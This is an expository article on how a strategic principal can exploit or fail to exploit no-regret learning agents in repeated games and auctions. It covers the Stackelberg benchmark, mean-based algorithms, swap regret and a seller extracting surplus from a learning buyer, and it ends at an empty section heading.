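# How a principal can steer a learning agent in repeated games

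## The repeated game, the learning agent and the benchmark

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can react to what the others did before. Game theorists usually assume that every player reasons about the future. A line of research that began with *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption for one of two players. This player, the agent, uses a learning algorithm, a rule that chooses the next action based on the payoffs of earlier rounds. The other player, the principal, knows the rule and can plan ahead. Researchers study how the principal should play over T rounds.

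Braverman and colleagues had advertising auctions in mind. A start-up that bids on its own name as a search keyword may be the only bidder, but the search engine can change the minimum price in response to past bids, using a formula it does not publish. The start-up may well leave the bidding to software. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024), the agent is a worker who joins a new team, does not yet know how much effort the job takes or what counts as good work, and adapts to the employer's rewards over time. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the principals are users and firms that hand tasks to AI agents and cannot see how much useful effort they are paying for.

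### Moving first

The payoff table below, from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), describes one round of the game. Each cell gives the principal's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Principal plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Principal plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the principal a higher payoff than Down whatever the agent does. If both players move at once, the agent can therefore expect Up and will choose Left, and each gets 1. If the principal instead commits to Down and the agent sees this before choosing, the agent prefers Right and the principal gets 2.

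A mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, gives the principal an even higher payoff. If the principal plays Down with probability q, the agent earns 1 − q on average from Left and q from Right. Right is a best response, meaning an action with the highest expected payoff against that mixture, when q is at least one half. When the agent plays Right, the principal averages 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q, so it wants the smallest q that still leads the agent to choose Right. At q = 0.51 the principal gets 2.49. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, and the principal gets 2.5 if the agent chooses Right.

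That 2.5 is the Stackelberg value of the game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In general it is

V = max u(α, b), over all mixed strategies α of the principal and all actions b that are best responses to α,

where u is the principal's expected payoff. In a single round the commitment has to be real. A principal that only announced Down would gain 1 by switching back to Up, and the agent would expect as much.

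Contracts have the same order of moves. In the one-shot principal-agent problem, the principal promises a payment for each possible outcome of a job, and the agent then decides how hard to work. The agent bears the cost of the effort, while the principal collects the proceeds and sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck. Economists call this conflict of interest moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which idling costs nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and brings the principal 1 or 7 with equal chance. High effort costs 2 and brings 7 with probability 5/6, otherwise 1. If the principal pays 1 when the job brings 1 and 3 when it brings 7, moderate effort leaves the agent 2 − 1 = 1 and high effort only 8/3 − 2 = 2/3, so the agent works moderately and the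 principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2. If the principal instead pays 3 when the job brings 7 and nothing otherwise, the agent is left with 1/2 at either level of effort. If the agent settles that tie in favour of high effort, the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, the most that any contract yields in this example. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) treats games given by payoff tables, contracts and the design of signals as cases of one model, in which a principal commits and an agent best responds, so the Stackelberg value is defined in each.

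### Repeating the game

Each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs over T rounds. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), the principal knows both players' payoffs, the agent's algorithm and T. But the agent can run its algorithm without knowing the principal's payoffs.

Models differ in how much the agent sees after each round. Under full feedback, it learns the payoff that each of its actions would have earned, as a worker might by watching colleagues. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took. An oblivious principal fixes its whole sequence of strategies before the first round, whereas an adaptive one can respond to what the agent has done. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove what an oblivious principal can gain and limits on what an adaptive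 one can gain, so each result holds in the harder case. Most later papers use the same convention.

### Regret

The standard measure of how well an agent learns is regret. Write r(i, t) for the payoff of action i in round t and iₜ for the action that the agent actually played. Then

Regret = maxᵢ Σₜ r(i, t) − Σₜ r(iₜ, t).

The first sum is what the best single action would have earned over all T rounds, and the second is what the agent earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret is o(T) for every payoff sequence, which means that regret per round becomes negligible as T grows. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that both sums use the same sequence of payoffs. Regret therefore does not account for the different offers an adaptive principal might have made if the agent had behaved differently. It also does not indicate which payoff sequence a principal would want to bring about.

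A no-regret agent has to randomise. No deterministic rule guarantees no regret, including Follow the Leader, which always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026) gives a short proof in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. An opponent who can predict the agent's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. After T rounds the agent has earned nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least T/2.

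Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge or exponential weights, is the best-known way to do so. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and full feedback it runs as follows:

1. Give each of the k actions a weight of 1, and choose a learning rate ε.
2. In each round, play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power of the payoff it had, or would have had. Return to step 2.

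With ε = 1, a payoff of 1 doubles the weight. Hartline uses that setting for a small example, and a run of four rounds with two actions, A and B, can go like this:

| Round | Weights (A, B) | Probabilities (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

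The agent's expected total payoff is 1.7. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round. Most of the loss comes in round 3, when A is no longer the better action but still has the larger weight.

The general guarantee is that the expected total is at least (1 − ε) times that of the best fixed action, minus (ln k)/ε. Since the best action earns at most T, the regret is at most εT + (ln k)/ε. A high learning rate makes the first term large and a low one the second. The two are equal at ε = √((ln k)/T), which gives a regret per round of at most

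2 √((ln k)/T).

For two actions this is 0.83 after four rounds, which is hardly a guarantee at all, but 0.017 after ten thousand.

A principal facing a no-regret agent does not need to make a credible promise. Suppose that in Conitzer's game the principal plays Down with probability 0.51 in every round and announces nothing. Right then earns the agent 0.02 more per round than Left, so every round of Left adds 0.02 to its expected regret. Over a hundred million rounds, multiplicative weights has a total regret of at most about 16,650, so the agent is expected to play Left in at most some 830,000 rounds, less than 1 per cent. The principal's average comes close to 2.49. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that the principal can earn at least (V − δ)T − o(T) against any no-regret agent, for any δ > 0, provided that no action of the agent is weakly dominated (matched or beaten by some mixture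 of its other actions, whatever the principal does). The Stackelberg value is thus the most that a static strategy, the same mixture in every round, can earn. This makes it the natural benchmark for a dynamic strategy, which changes over time and earns more against some algorithms.

### What makes an agent predictable

Multiplicative weights belongs to a larger family called Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, or FTRL. Let Sₜ be the list of the actions' total payoffs before round t. An FTRL agent plays the probability distribution y that maximises

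η ⟨Sₜ, y⟩ − h(y),

where ⟨Sₜ, y⟩ is the average of the totals weighted by y, η is a learning rate, and h is a penalty, the regularizer, that keeps the agent from jumping to the current leader. If h is the negative entropy, Σ yᵢ ln yᵢ, the solution is multiplicative weights, with η equal to ln(1 + ε) in the notation above. If h is half the sum of the squares of the yᵢ, the agent responds in a straight line. With two actions whose totals, after multiplication by η, differ by 0.4, the leader gets probability 0.70 under the squared penalty and about 0.60 under entropy. Once the difference reaches 1, the squared penalty gives the leader everything, while entropy always leaves the other action a small chance.

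Braverman and colleagues isolated the property that matters most to a principal. Let σ(i, t) be the total that action i would have earned up to round t. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if, whenever

σ(i, t) < σ(j, t) − γT

for some other action j, it plays i in round t with probability at most γ. It is mean-based if this holds for some γ that goes to zero as T grows. In words, the agent rarely plays an action whose record is clearly worse than another's.

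The proof for multiplicative weights is short. The probability of i is at most the ratio of i's weight to j's, and this ratio shrinks exponentially as i's total falls further behind j's. With two actions, a million rounds and the learning rate from above, the formula of Braverman and colleagues gives a γ of about 0.016. An action that trails by about 16,200 points, out of a possible million, therefore has a probability of at most 1.6 per cent, and the true figure is far smaller.

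They prove the same property for two other common algorithms. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds a fresh random bonus to each action's total in every round and plays the action with the largest sum. EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to bandit feedback. It keeps a small minimum probability on every action and divides each observed payoff by the probability of the action it chose. An action that is chosen with probability 1/4 and yields 0.5 is credited with 2, and on average an action's credit equals its true payoff. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis derive closely related bounds for FTRL with several regularizers, as long as the learning rate is not too small. A mean-based algorithm can still learn badly. Follow the Leader is mean-based, and its regret can be as large as T/2.

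The condition makes the agent predictable because the totals σ(i, t) depend only on the principal's moves and the agent's payoff table, so an oblivious principal can calculate them before play begins. In Conitzer's game with a million rounds and γ = 0.016, after 300,000 rounds of Up and 200,000 of Down, Left has a total of 300,000 and Right 200,000, and the agent is almost certain to play Left. Each further round of Down cuts Left's lead by one. The agent stays with Left for about 84,000 of these rounds, and after about 116,000 it has moved to Right. In between, the totals are too close for the condition to determine the agent's move, but that window is only 2γT rounds long, and its share of the game shrinks to zero as T grows.

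Deng and colleagues therefore describe the state of a mean-based agent with N actions by N running totals, which the principal's choices change. Only the differences between the totals matter, so N − 1 numbers are enough. This description doesn't depend on the details of the agent's algorithm, so one plan can work against every mean-based agent.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret compares the agent with a single action held throughout. Swap regret is more demanding. As *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) describes it, the comparison is with every fixed remapping of the agent's actions:

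Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [ r(π(iₜ), t) − r(iₜ, t) ],

where π is any rule of the form "wherever I played A, play this instead; wherever I played B, play that". Four rounds are enough to show the difference.

| Round | Agent plays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent earns 2. Playing A in every round would have earned 1, B also 1, and C 2, so the regret is zero. But if the agent had kept A in rounds 1 and 2 and replaced B with C in rounds 3 and 4, it would have earned 3, so the swap regret is 1. C did no better overall than the agent's own play only because it did poorly in rounds 1 and 2, when the agent was playing A.

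An algorithm is no-swap-regret if its expected swap regret is o(T). Hartline describes a standard construction, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, that builds such an algorithm from k copies of an ordinary no-regret one, with a regret bound up to k times as large. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is also no-regret, since "always play C" is one of the permitted remappings. Deng and colleagues point out that the converse holds when the agent has only two actions. Ordinary regret then covers every remapping except the one that exchanges the two actions, and the gain from that exchange is the sum of the gains from "always play A" and "always play B". If both of those gains are at most o(T), so is their sum, so a no-regret agent can fail to be no-swap-regret only if it has at least three actions.

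## A three-action game in which the principal beats the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that a principal can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value V. Their proof generalises the small adjustment that worked in Conitzer's game. They then construct a game in which a principal that changes its play once, halfway through, earns far more than V.

### The floor

Let α be the principal's best commitment and b the agent's best response to it, so that the principal earns u(α, b) = V. Against α, action b may only tie with some other action. But if b is not weakly dominated, there is another mixture α′ against which b beats every other action by at least some κ > 0. (This follows from Farkas's lemma, a basic result about systems of linear inequalities.) In every round the principal plays

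α* = (1 − δ)α + δα′

for some small δ. Each round in which the agent plays anything other than b then adds at least δκ to its expected regret. If the agent's total regret is at most R, it departs from b in at most R/(δκ) rounds, and for a no-regret agent this is o(T). The principal therefore earns at least

VT − δ(V − u(α′, b))T − o(T).

In Conitzer's game α is an even mixture, α′ is Down and κ is 1, so playing Down with probability 0.51 corresponds to δ = 0.02. A smaller δ would reduce the principal's loss per round, but the agent could take longer to settle on Right.

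The condition on b is necessary. Suppose the agent has two actions that always give it the same payoff, and the principal gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. The Stackelberg value is 1, because the definition breaks ties in the principal's favour. But an agent that always plays the second action has no regret and leaves the principal with 0. Such cases are rare, because a small random change to the agent's payoffs almost surely removes them (*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, 2024). Actions that are never a best response don't cause this problem, since b cannot be one of them.

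The floor can also fail when the principal faces more than one agent. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two agents who each have two actions. One pair of actions gives both agents 1 and the principal 0. Another gives all three players 1. Any other pair gives the agents nothing. The principal has only one action, so it can't influence the agents. With several agents, the Stackelberg value is defined by having them respond to the principal's commitment with a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent best responds to the others. If the principal may pick the equilibrium, the value here is 1. But two no-regret agents can start on the pair that gives the principal 0 and never have a reason to leave it.

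This benchmark may be too generous to the principal, so D'Andrea changes the principal's payoffs so that every equilibrium between the agents gives it 0, and constructs two no-regret algorithms that fall into a cycle of three rounds. The agents coordinate on one pair, then on the other, and then miscoordinate, which gives the principal −1. Each agent earns 2 points per cycle, and no fixed action would earn it more, while the principal averages −1/3 per round. If the agents have no internal regret, a variant of swap regret that replaces one action at a time, the principal can still guarantee itself a lower payoff, close to what it would get if the agents answered its commitment with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which no agent can gain by swapping any of its actions for another.

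### One switch from Top to Bottom

The game of Deng and colleagues has one agent with three actions. The principal's payoff comes first, and e is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Take e = 0.1 and suppose the principal commits to Top with probability p. The agent then expects 1.1p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid and 0 from Right.

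| Probability of Top | Agent's best response | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and 10/11 | Right | 2 − 4p |
| Above 10/11 | Left | 0 |

Since 2 − 4p is at most 0 when p is at least one half, the Stackelberg value is 0. The principal wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right, which would give the principal 2, but a best-responding agent answers Bottom with Mid. Without Mid, the agent would answer Bottom with Right and the Stackelberg value would be 2.

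A dynamic strategy can keep a mean-based agent away from Mid for long enough. Suppose T is 1,000 and the principal plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. Assume for now that the agent always plays the action with the highest running total, as every mean-based algorithm nearly does in a long game.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Agent's action since the row above | Principal's total |
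|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

In the first half, Left builds a 50-point lead over Right, and Mid falls 500 points behind Right. After the principal switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round, and Right overtakes it at about round 550. Mid has the highest payoff in every round from the switch on, but its total at that point is still −450, and it catches up with Right only as the game ends. From about round 550 until the end, the agent plays Right and the principal collects 2 per round.

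The figure of 900 assumes that the agent switches sharply, which real algorithms do not do. If the agent runs multiplicative weights with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of √((ln 3)/T), the principal earns only about 260 in 1,000 rounds. Left's advantage of 0.1 per round builds up slowly, so the agent still plays Right quite often in the first half, and the principal loses 2 each time. Over a million rounds the principal earns about 867,000, or 0.87 per round, and the average approaches 0.9 as T grows. Deng and colleagues also let e shrink, setting it to √γ, where γ is the mean-based parameter of the agent's algorithm. Left's lead then passes the threshold γT after √γ · T rounds, a share of the game that shrinks to zero as T grows, and the principal earns T − o(T), or almost 1 per round.

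In the idealised game, the agent earns 50 points from Left in the first 500 rounds, loses them in the next 50, and earns 0 from Right, for a total of 0. Mid or Right in every round would also have earned 0, and Left would have lost 450, so the agent's regret is 0. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, analyse the game period by period and find that any mean-based agent earns at least −(1.5√γ + 2γ)T against this plan. Since the best fixed action earns 0, such an agent's regret is o(T). They conclude that mean-based agents are "predictable" more than they are exploitable. This game gives that conclusion some support, because the agent would also have earned 0 if the principal had committed to the even mixture, though it would have earned 100 if the principal had played Top throughout.

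The agent's swap regret, however, is 450, or 0.45 per round. In each of the 450 rounds in which the agent played Right, Mid would have given it a payoff of 1. Replacing Right with Mid would therefore have raised its total payoff from 0 to 450, while replacing Left with another action would have added nothing.

### Low swap regret removes the gain

A no-swap-regret agent would respond differently to the same plan because, as Hartline explains, it in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record for Right, in which Mid gains a point on Right every round. So in a long game the agent moves to Mid almost at once, and the principal loses 2 in nearly every remaining round.

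In the general argument, we group the rounds by the agent's action. For each action b, let αᵇ be the principal's average mixture over the rounds in which the agent played b. If b is a best response to αᵇ, the principal earned an average of at most V per round in those rounds, by the definition of the Stackelberg value. If b is not a best response, the agent could have gained by replacing it, and this gain counts towards its swap regret. For a no-swap-regret agent, these gains total only o(T), so the principal's excess over VT should also be o(T).

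One step needs care. The agent's loss per round from playing b might itself shrink as T grows, and many rounds with a tiny loss are compatible with low swap regret. Hartline's proof deals with this directly. Let W(b, r) be the most the principal can earn per round with a mixture against which b falls short of a best response by at most r. This is the solution of a linear program in which r appears in the constraints, so W cannot rise abruptly from V as r moves away from zero. There is a constant C, which depends only on the game, such that

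W(b, r) ≤ V + C·r

for every b and r. Adding this up over all rounds gives

principal's total ≤ VT + C × (agent's swap regret).

If the swap regret is o(T), so is the excess over VT. The argument applies to any sequence of play, so it also covers adaptive principals.

In the three-action game, C is 2. If the agent tolerates a loss of r from playing Right, the principal can lower the probability of Top to (1 − r)/2 and earn 2r. The principal never earns more than 0 when the agent plays Left or Mid. The idealised plan reaches this bound exactly, since 2 × 450 = 900. Three copies of multiplicative weights, combined by the Blum–Mansour construction, have a swap regret of at most about 12,600 over a million rounds, so the principal can earn at most about 25,000 against them, compared with 867,000 against ordinary multiplicative weights.

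In other games C can be very large. Hartline gives an example in which the principal earns 1 if it plays Up and the agent plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The agent earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, but C is 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, if the principal plays Up and the agent plays Left for a million rounds, the principal earns a million while the agent's swap regret is only 1,000. The cap still holds in the limit, but the game may have to be very long before the cap limits the principal's earnings much.

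*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* states the same result geometrically. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of joint play that a principal can bring about against it, where a pattern gives the share of rounds in which each pair of actions is played. If the agent has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of the patterns in which the agent best responds to some mixture of the principal's actions, and all averages of these patterns. The principal's payoff from an average is the average of its payoffs, so no average pays more than the best single pattern, which pays V. Against the idealised agent, the principal produced a pattern of 50 per cent Top and Left, 5 per cent Bottom and Left, and 45 per cent Bottom and Right. This pattern is outside the no-swap-regret menu because the principal plays Bottom whenever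 the agent plays Right, and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

An agent that wants this protection in every game must have low swap regret. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) take any algorithm that has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs and build a game in which the principal can make the agent face that sequence. The principal's payoff in each cell is half of what the agent would gain there by making the swap that causes the regret. A best-responding agent never gains from a swap, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0. But the principal earns R/2 by replaying the sequence. The Right column of the three-action game has the same form, since the principal's payoffs of −2 and 2 are twice what the agent would gain by replacing Right with Mid.

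*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states that a no-regret algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if it is also no-swap-regret. Non-manipulable means that the principal can do no better in the long run than repeat one mixed strategy. This result does not settle whether an agent should want low swap regret, because the principal can gain without the agent losing.

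With two agents, low swap regret is no longer enough. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, the principal and both agents choose 0 or 1. Each agent earns 1 if it matches the principal, and the principal earns 1 if the agents choose differently. Both agents run the same Blum–Mansour algorithm, so they always have the same probabilities, but they draw their actions independently. They differ most often when those probabilities are even, and the principal then earns 1/2 per round on average. The principal can keep the probabilities almost exactly even by alternating between 0 and 1 every round. If it tosses a fair coin each round, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both agents in the same direction, and they agree more often. A biased coin does not keep the probabilities even either.

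The proven advantage of alternation is only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not vanish as T grows. The same paper constructs algorithms that restore the protection if all the agents use them. These algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithms can restore the protection in general.

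### Two actions and constant-sum games

If the agent has only two actions, the cap holds for every no-regret agent, including a mean-based one. No regret implies no swap regret in these games, as the previous section showed, so the proof above applies. Deng and colleagues therefore had to give the agent at least three actions in their example.

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same number c. Let ᾱ be the principal's average mixture over all T rounds. A no-regret agent earns at least what its best response to ᾱ would have earned, minus o(T). The principal earns the rest of cT, which is at most what it would have earned by committing to ᾱ in every round, plus o(T). No commitment earns more than V per round, so the principal earns at most VT + o(T).

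*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) turns this into an exact budget for zero-sum games, in which c is 0:

principal's total = VT + agent's regret − T × (V − what ᾱ guarantees per round).

In a zero-sum game, the principal's surplus above VT can't exceed the agent's regret, and it is smaller if the principal's average play differs from the mixture that guarantees V. If the agent has three actions, its payoffs span a range of 1 and it runs multiplicative weights, the surplus is at most about 2,100 over a million rounds. Regret doesn't limit the surplus in the three-action game, because the players' payoffs don't always sum to zero. They add up to −3 when Top meets Mid and to 2 when Bottom meets Right, so the principal could earn 900 even from an agent with no regret by steering play towards the cells with a larger sum.

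### The best plan as a path

Playing Top and then Bottom was a good plan for one game. To find the best plan in general, Deng and colleagues treat the agent's N running totals as the coordinates of a point that the principal moves, starting from the origin. Each action b has a region of the space where its total is the highest, so a mean-based agent plays b there.

The principal's plan is a list of steps. In step i it plays a mixture αᵢ for a share tᵢ of the game, and the shares add up to 1. If w(α, b) is the agent's payoff from b against α, the step moves the point in a straight line from Pᵢ₋₁ to

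Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ · (w(αᵢ, b₁), …, w(αᵢ, b_N)).

If a step would cross from one region into another, the principal splits it at the boundary, so that the agent has a single action bᵢ during each step. On a boundary two actions are tied, and the principal may choose between them, because a slight change to the earlier part of the path would break the tie either way. The plan earns

U = Σᵢ tᵢ · u(αᵢ, bᵢ)

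per round. Let U* be the highest value that such plans can reach or approach. Deng and colleagues prove that an oblivious principal can earn at least (U* − ε)T − o(T) against any mean-based agent, for every ε > 0. They also prove that no oblivious strategy can guarantee more against all of them. For the second part they construct a mean-based agent that, whenever several actions are nearly tied, plays the one that is worst for the principal. Against a particular algorithm with more convenient habits, the principal may be able to do better than U*.

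In the three-action game, Right's total is always 0, so the totals of Left and Mid fully describe the state. Each round of Top adds 0.1 to Left's total and subtracts 1 from Mid's, while each round of Bottom subtracts 1 from Left's total and adds 1 to Mid's.

The search can be narrowed by merging consecutive steps that lie in the same region. The agent's action is the same in both, so a single step with the average mixture ends at the same point and earns the principal the same amount. A plan therefore only needs to change its mixture at boundaries. In the example, the agent plays Left during 500 rounds of Top and the following 50 rounds of Bottom. The principal could replace these with 550 rounds of a mixture that plays Top with probability 10/11. Left and Right would stay level while Mid fell to −450, and the path would run along the boundary between the Left and Right regions.

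The problem is also scale-invariant because the regions are cones that meet at the origin. Doubling the length of every step doubles every position and leaves the agent's actions unchanged. If a path leads from a point P back to P, the principal can repeat it as often as it likes, and the steps needed to first reach P become a negligible fraction of a long game. The principal can also repeat a path that leads from P to λP with λ > 1, since each loop is a larger copy of the last one. If λ were below 1, the loops would shrink towards the origin, and their total length would be too short to fill a long game.

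With these tools one can check that no plan earns more than 0.9 per round in the three-action game with e = 0.1. The principal profits only from playing Bottom while the agent plays Right, which requires Mid's total to be at most 0. Suppose the principal plays Top for *a* rounds while the agent plays Left. Mid falls by *a*, but Left gains 0.1*a*, and the principal must play Bottom for 0.1*a* rounds to remove that lead. Mid is then at −0.9*a*, so the principal can play 0.9*a* profitable rounds before Mid returns to 0. In total, the principal earns 1.8*a* in 2*a* rounds, or 0.9 per round. Playing Top while the agent plays Right allows more profitable rounds, but each round of Top loses as much as the extra round of Bottom earns. A detour through the region where the agent plays Mid loses 2 per round and leaves Mid's total unchanged.

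After merging, this best plan has two steps, one in Left's region and one in Right's. Deng and colleagues conjecture that something similar is true in general, and that one of two kinds of path always achieves U*:

- a path that starts at the origin and has at most N steps, each in a different region
- a path of at most N steps, each in a different region, that leads from some point P to λP with λ ≥ 1.

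Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that Deng and colleagues gave no efficient algorithm for the control problem, and lists whether one exists as an open question. In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis still listed as open a question closely related to the second case, which is when a short repeating plan is nearly optimal in a game without a fixed end.

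A proof of the conjecture would be useful, though it would not make the control problem easy. Deng and colleagues did not know how to solve that problem in finite time. For paths of the first kind, once the principal has fixed the order in which it visits the regions, finding the best mixtures and step lengths is a linear program. The number of possible orders rises from 15 with three actions to about 9.9 million with ten, and it grows faster than exponentially. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the later proofs that finding the best plan is computationally hard.

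## A seller and a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues began the subject with a model in which the principal, unlike in the games above, does not know exactly what each action is worth to the agent. A seller, the principal, offers one item in each of T rounds to a buyer, the agent. In each round, the item's value to the buyer is an independent draw from a distribution D on the numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer sees the value before bidding, while the seller knows only D.

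The buyer chooses from a fixed list of bids. The seller sets a probability of winning and a price for each bid, and may change both every round. The price can't exceed the bid, and raising the bid can't lower the chance of winning or the expected payment. The buyer can always bid 0, which wins nothing and costs nothing.

The buyer runs a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each value, so it can learn to bid more when the item is worth more to it. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would have with the best fixed rule that assigns one bid to each value. If the original algorithm is mean-based, so is the collection of copies.

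### The best fixed price and the welfare

The seller's simplest plan is to set a fixed reserve price p, which is both the lowest bid it accepts and the amount the winner pays. This earns p · Pr(v ≥ p) per round. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no one-round selling mechanism earns more from a single rational buyer than the best such price, called the Myerson price. Hartline identifies the revenue from this price as the Stackelberg value of the pricing game. A seller who posts the Myerson price in all T rounds earns T times this revenue, up to o(T), from any no-regret buyer.

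The welfare is the buyer's average value for the item. A buyer that always bids 0 gets a total payoff of 0, so a no-regret buyer can lose at most o(T) over T rounds. The seller can therefore collect at most T times the welfare, plus o(T).

In the example of Braverman and colleagues, the item is worth 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. A price of 1/4 sells every time, a price of 1/2 sells half the time, and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time. Each earns 1/4 per round, and no other price earns more. The welfare is 1/2 per round. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price brings in 300 and the welfare is 600.

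### Free items first, high prices later

Suppose the seller allows only the bids 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always wins, and it costs nothing in the first 600 rounds and 1 in each of the last 600. The table shows the total a bid of 1 would have earned by each point if the buyer's value had been the same in every round. A bid of 0 always earns 0.

| Value | After round 600 | After round 800 | After round 1,200 |
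|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | 0 | −300 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

As before, we assume that the buyer always plays the action with the best record. When the item is worth 1/4, bidding 1 earns the buyer 1/4 per round while the item is free and then loses 3/4 per round, so the buyer stops bidding 1 after round 800. When the item is worth 1/2, the losses in the second half use up the gains from the first half only at the very end, so the buyer keeps paying 1 for the item until then.

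From round 601 to round 800 the seller therefore collects 1 in every round, for 200 in all. In the remaining 400 rounds it sells only when the value is 1/2 or 1, which happens half the time, and collects another 200. The total is 400, a third more than any fixed price brings in.

The buyer has no regret, since no fixed bid would have earned it more at any of the three values. The seller still beats the Stackelberg value, which could not happen in the two-action games of the previous section. The buyer has only two bids here too, but because its value is private, a complete strategy assigns a bid to each of the three values, which gives the buyer eight strategies.

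Whether the buyer loses from this depends on what the seller would otherwise have done. The buyer keeps 150 in total, all from rounds when the item is worth 1. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 would have left the buyer with 300, 150 and 0 respectively, and the seller would earn the same from each. The seller earns 100 more than at a fixed price of 1/2, entirely by selling more often. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can gain in general from using an algorithm that the seller can exploit.

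### Taking almost the whole welfare

With more bids, the seller can take nearly everything. Each bid again has a free period followed by a price of 1, but the free periods come one after another, and a bid wins nothing before its free period. If each free period takes up a tenth of the remaining rounds, then in a game of 1,200 rounds the first bid is free for 120 rounds, the second for the next 108, the third for about the next 97, and so on.

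A buyer with value v gains v per round from the free bid, so after a free period of L rounds that bid has a record of vL. The bid then costs 1, so its record falls by 1 − v per round, while the record of the next bid, which is now free, rises by v. The gap between them closes by 1 per round whatever v is, so the buyer pays 1 per round for vL rounds before it moves to the free bid. The seller thus charges the buyer in proportion to v without ever observing it. After the first free period, a buyer with a value of 1/2 pays for 60 rounds, and one with a value of 1/4 pays for 30.

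The buyer's accumulated gain at the end of each free period is v times the length of that period, so the gain shrinks towards zero as the periods do. (Values close to 1 are an exception. At a value of 1 the buyer stays with the first bid and pays 1 in every round after the first 120.) With 22 such bids and the three values of the example, the seller collects about 543 of the 600 available, and the buyer keeps about 30. The rest is lost because the buyer with a value of 1/4 or 1/2 stops buying shortly before the end.

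Braverman and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 a seller can earn at least (1 − ε) times the welfare per round, minus o(T) in total, from any mean-based buyer. The seller needs to know that the buyer is mean-based, but the seller's schedule doesn't depend on the distribution D of the buyer's values.

They also call this auction "unnatural". It does not resemble the auctions that search engines run, and it works only if the buyer seriously considers bidding far above the item's value. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value is a dominated strategy, so a buyer can rule out such bids in advance and still have no regret.

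A related complaint is that nobody would go on paying 1 for an item worth 1/2. Braverman and colleagues reply that this looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's schedule, since a buyer who doesn't know it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. The two-bid example gives this reply some support, because a buyer that refused to overbid would have passed up 600 rounds of free items whenever its value was below 1. But at those values it would have ended with a total of 0, exactly what the learning buyer gets. A buyer therefore gives up little by refusing to overbid, and the full-extraction result is best read as a limit on what the mean-based property alone can guarantee.

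### Falling reserves

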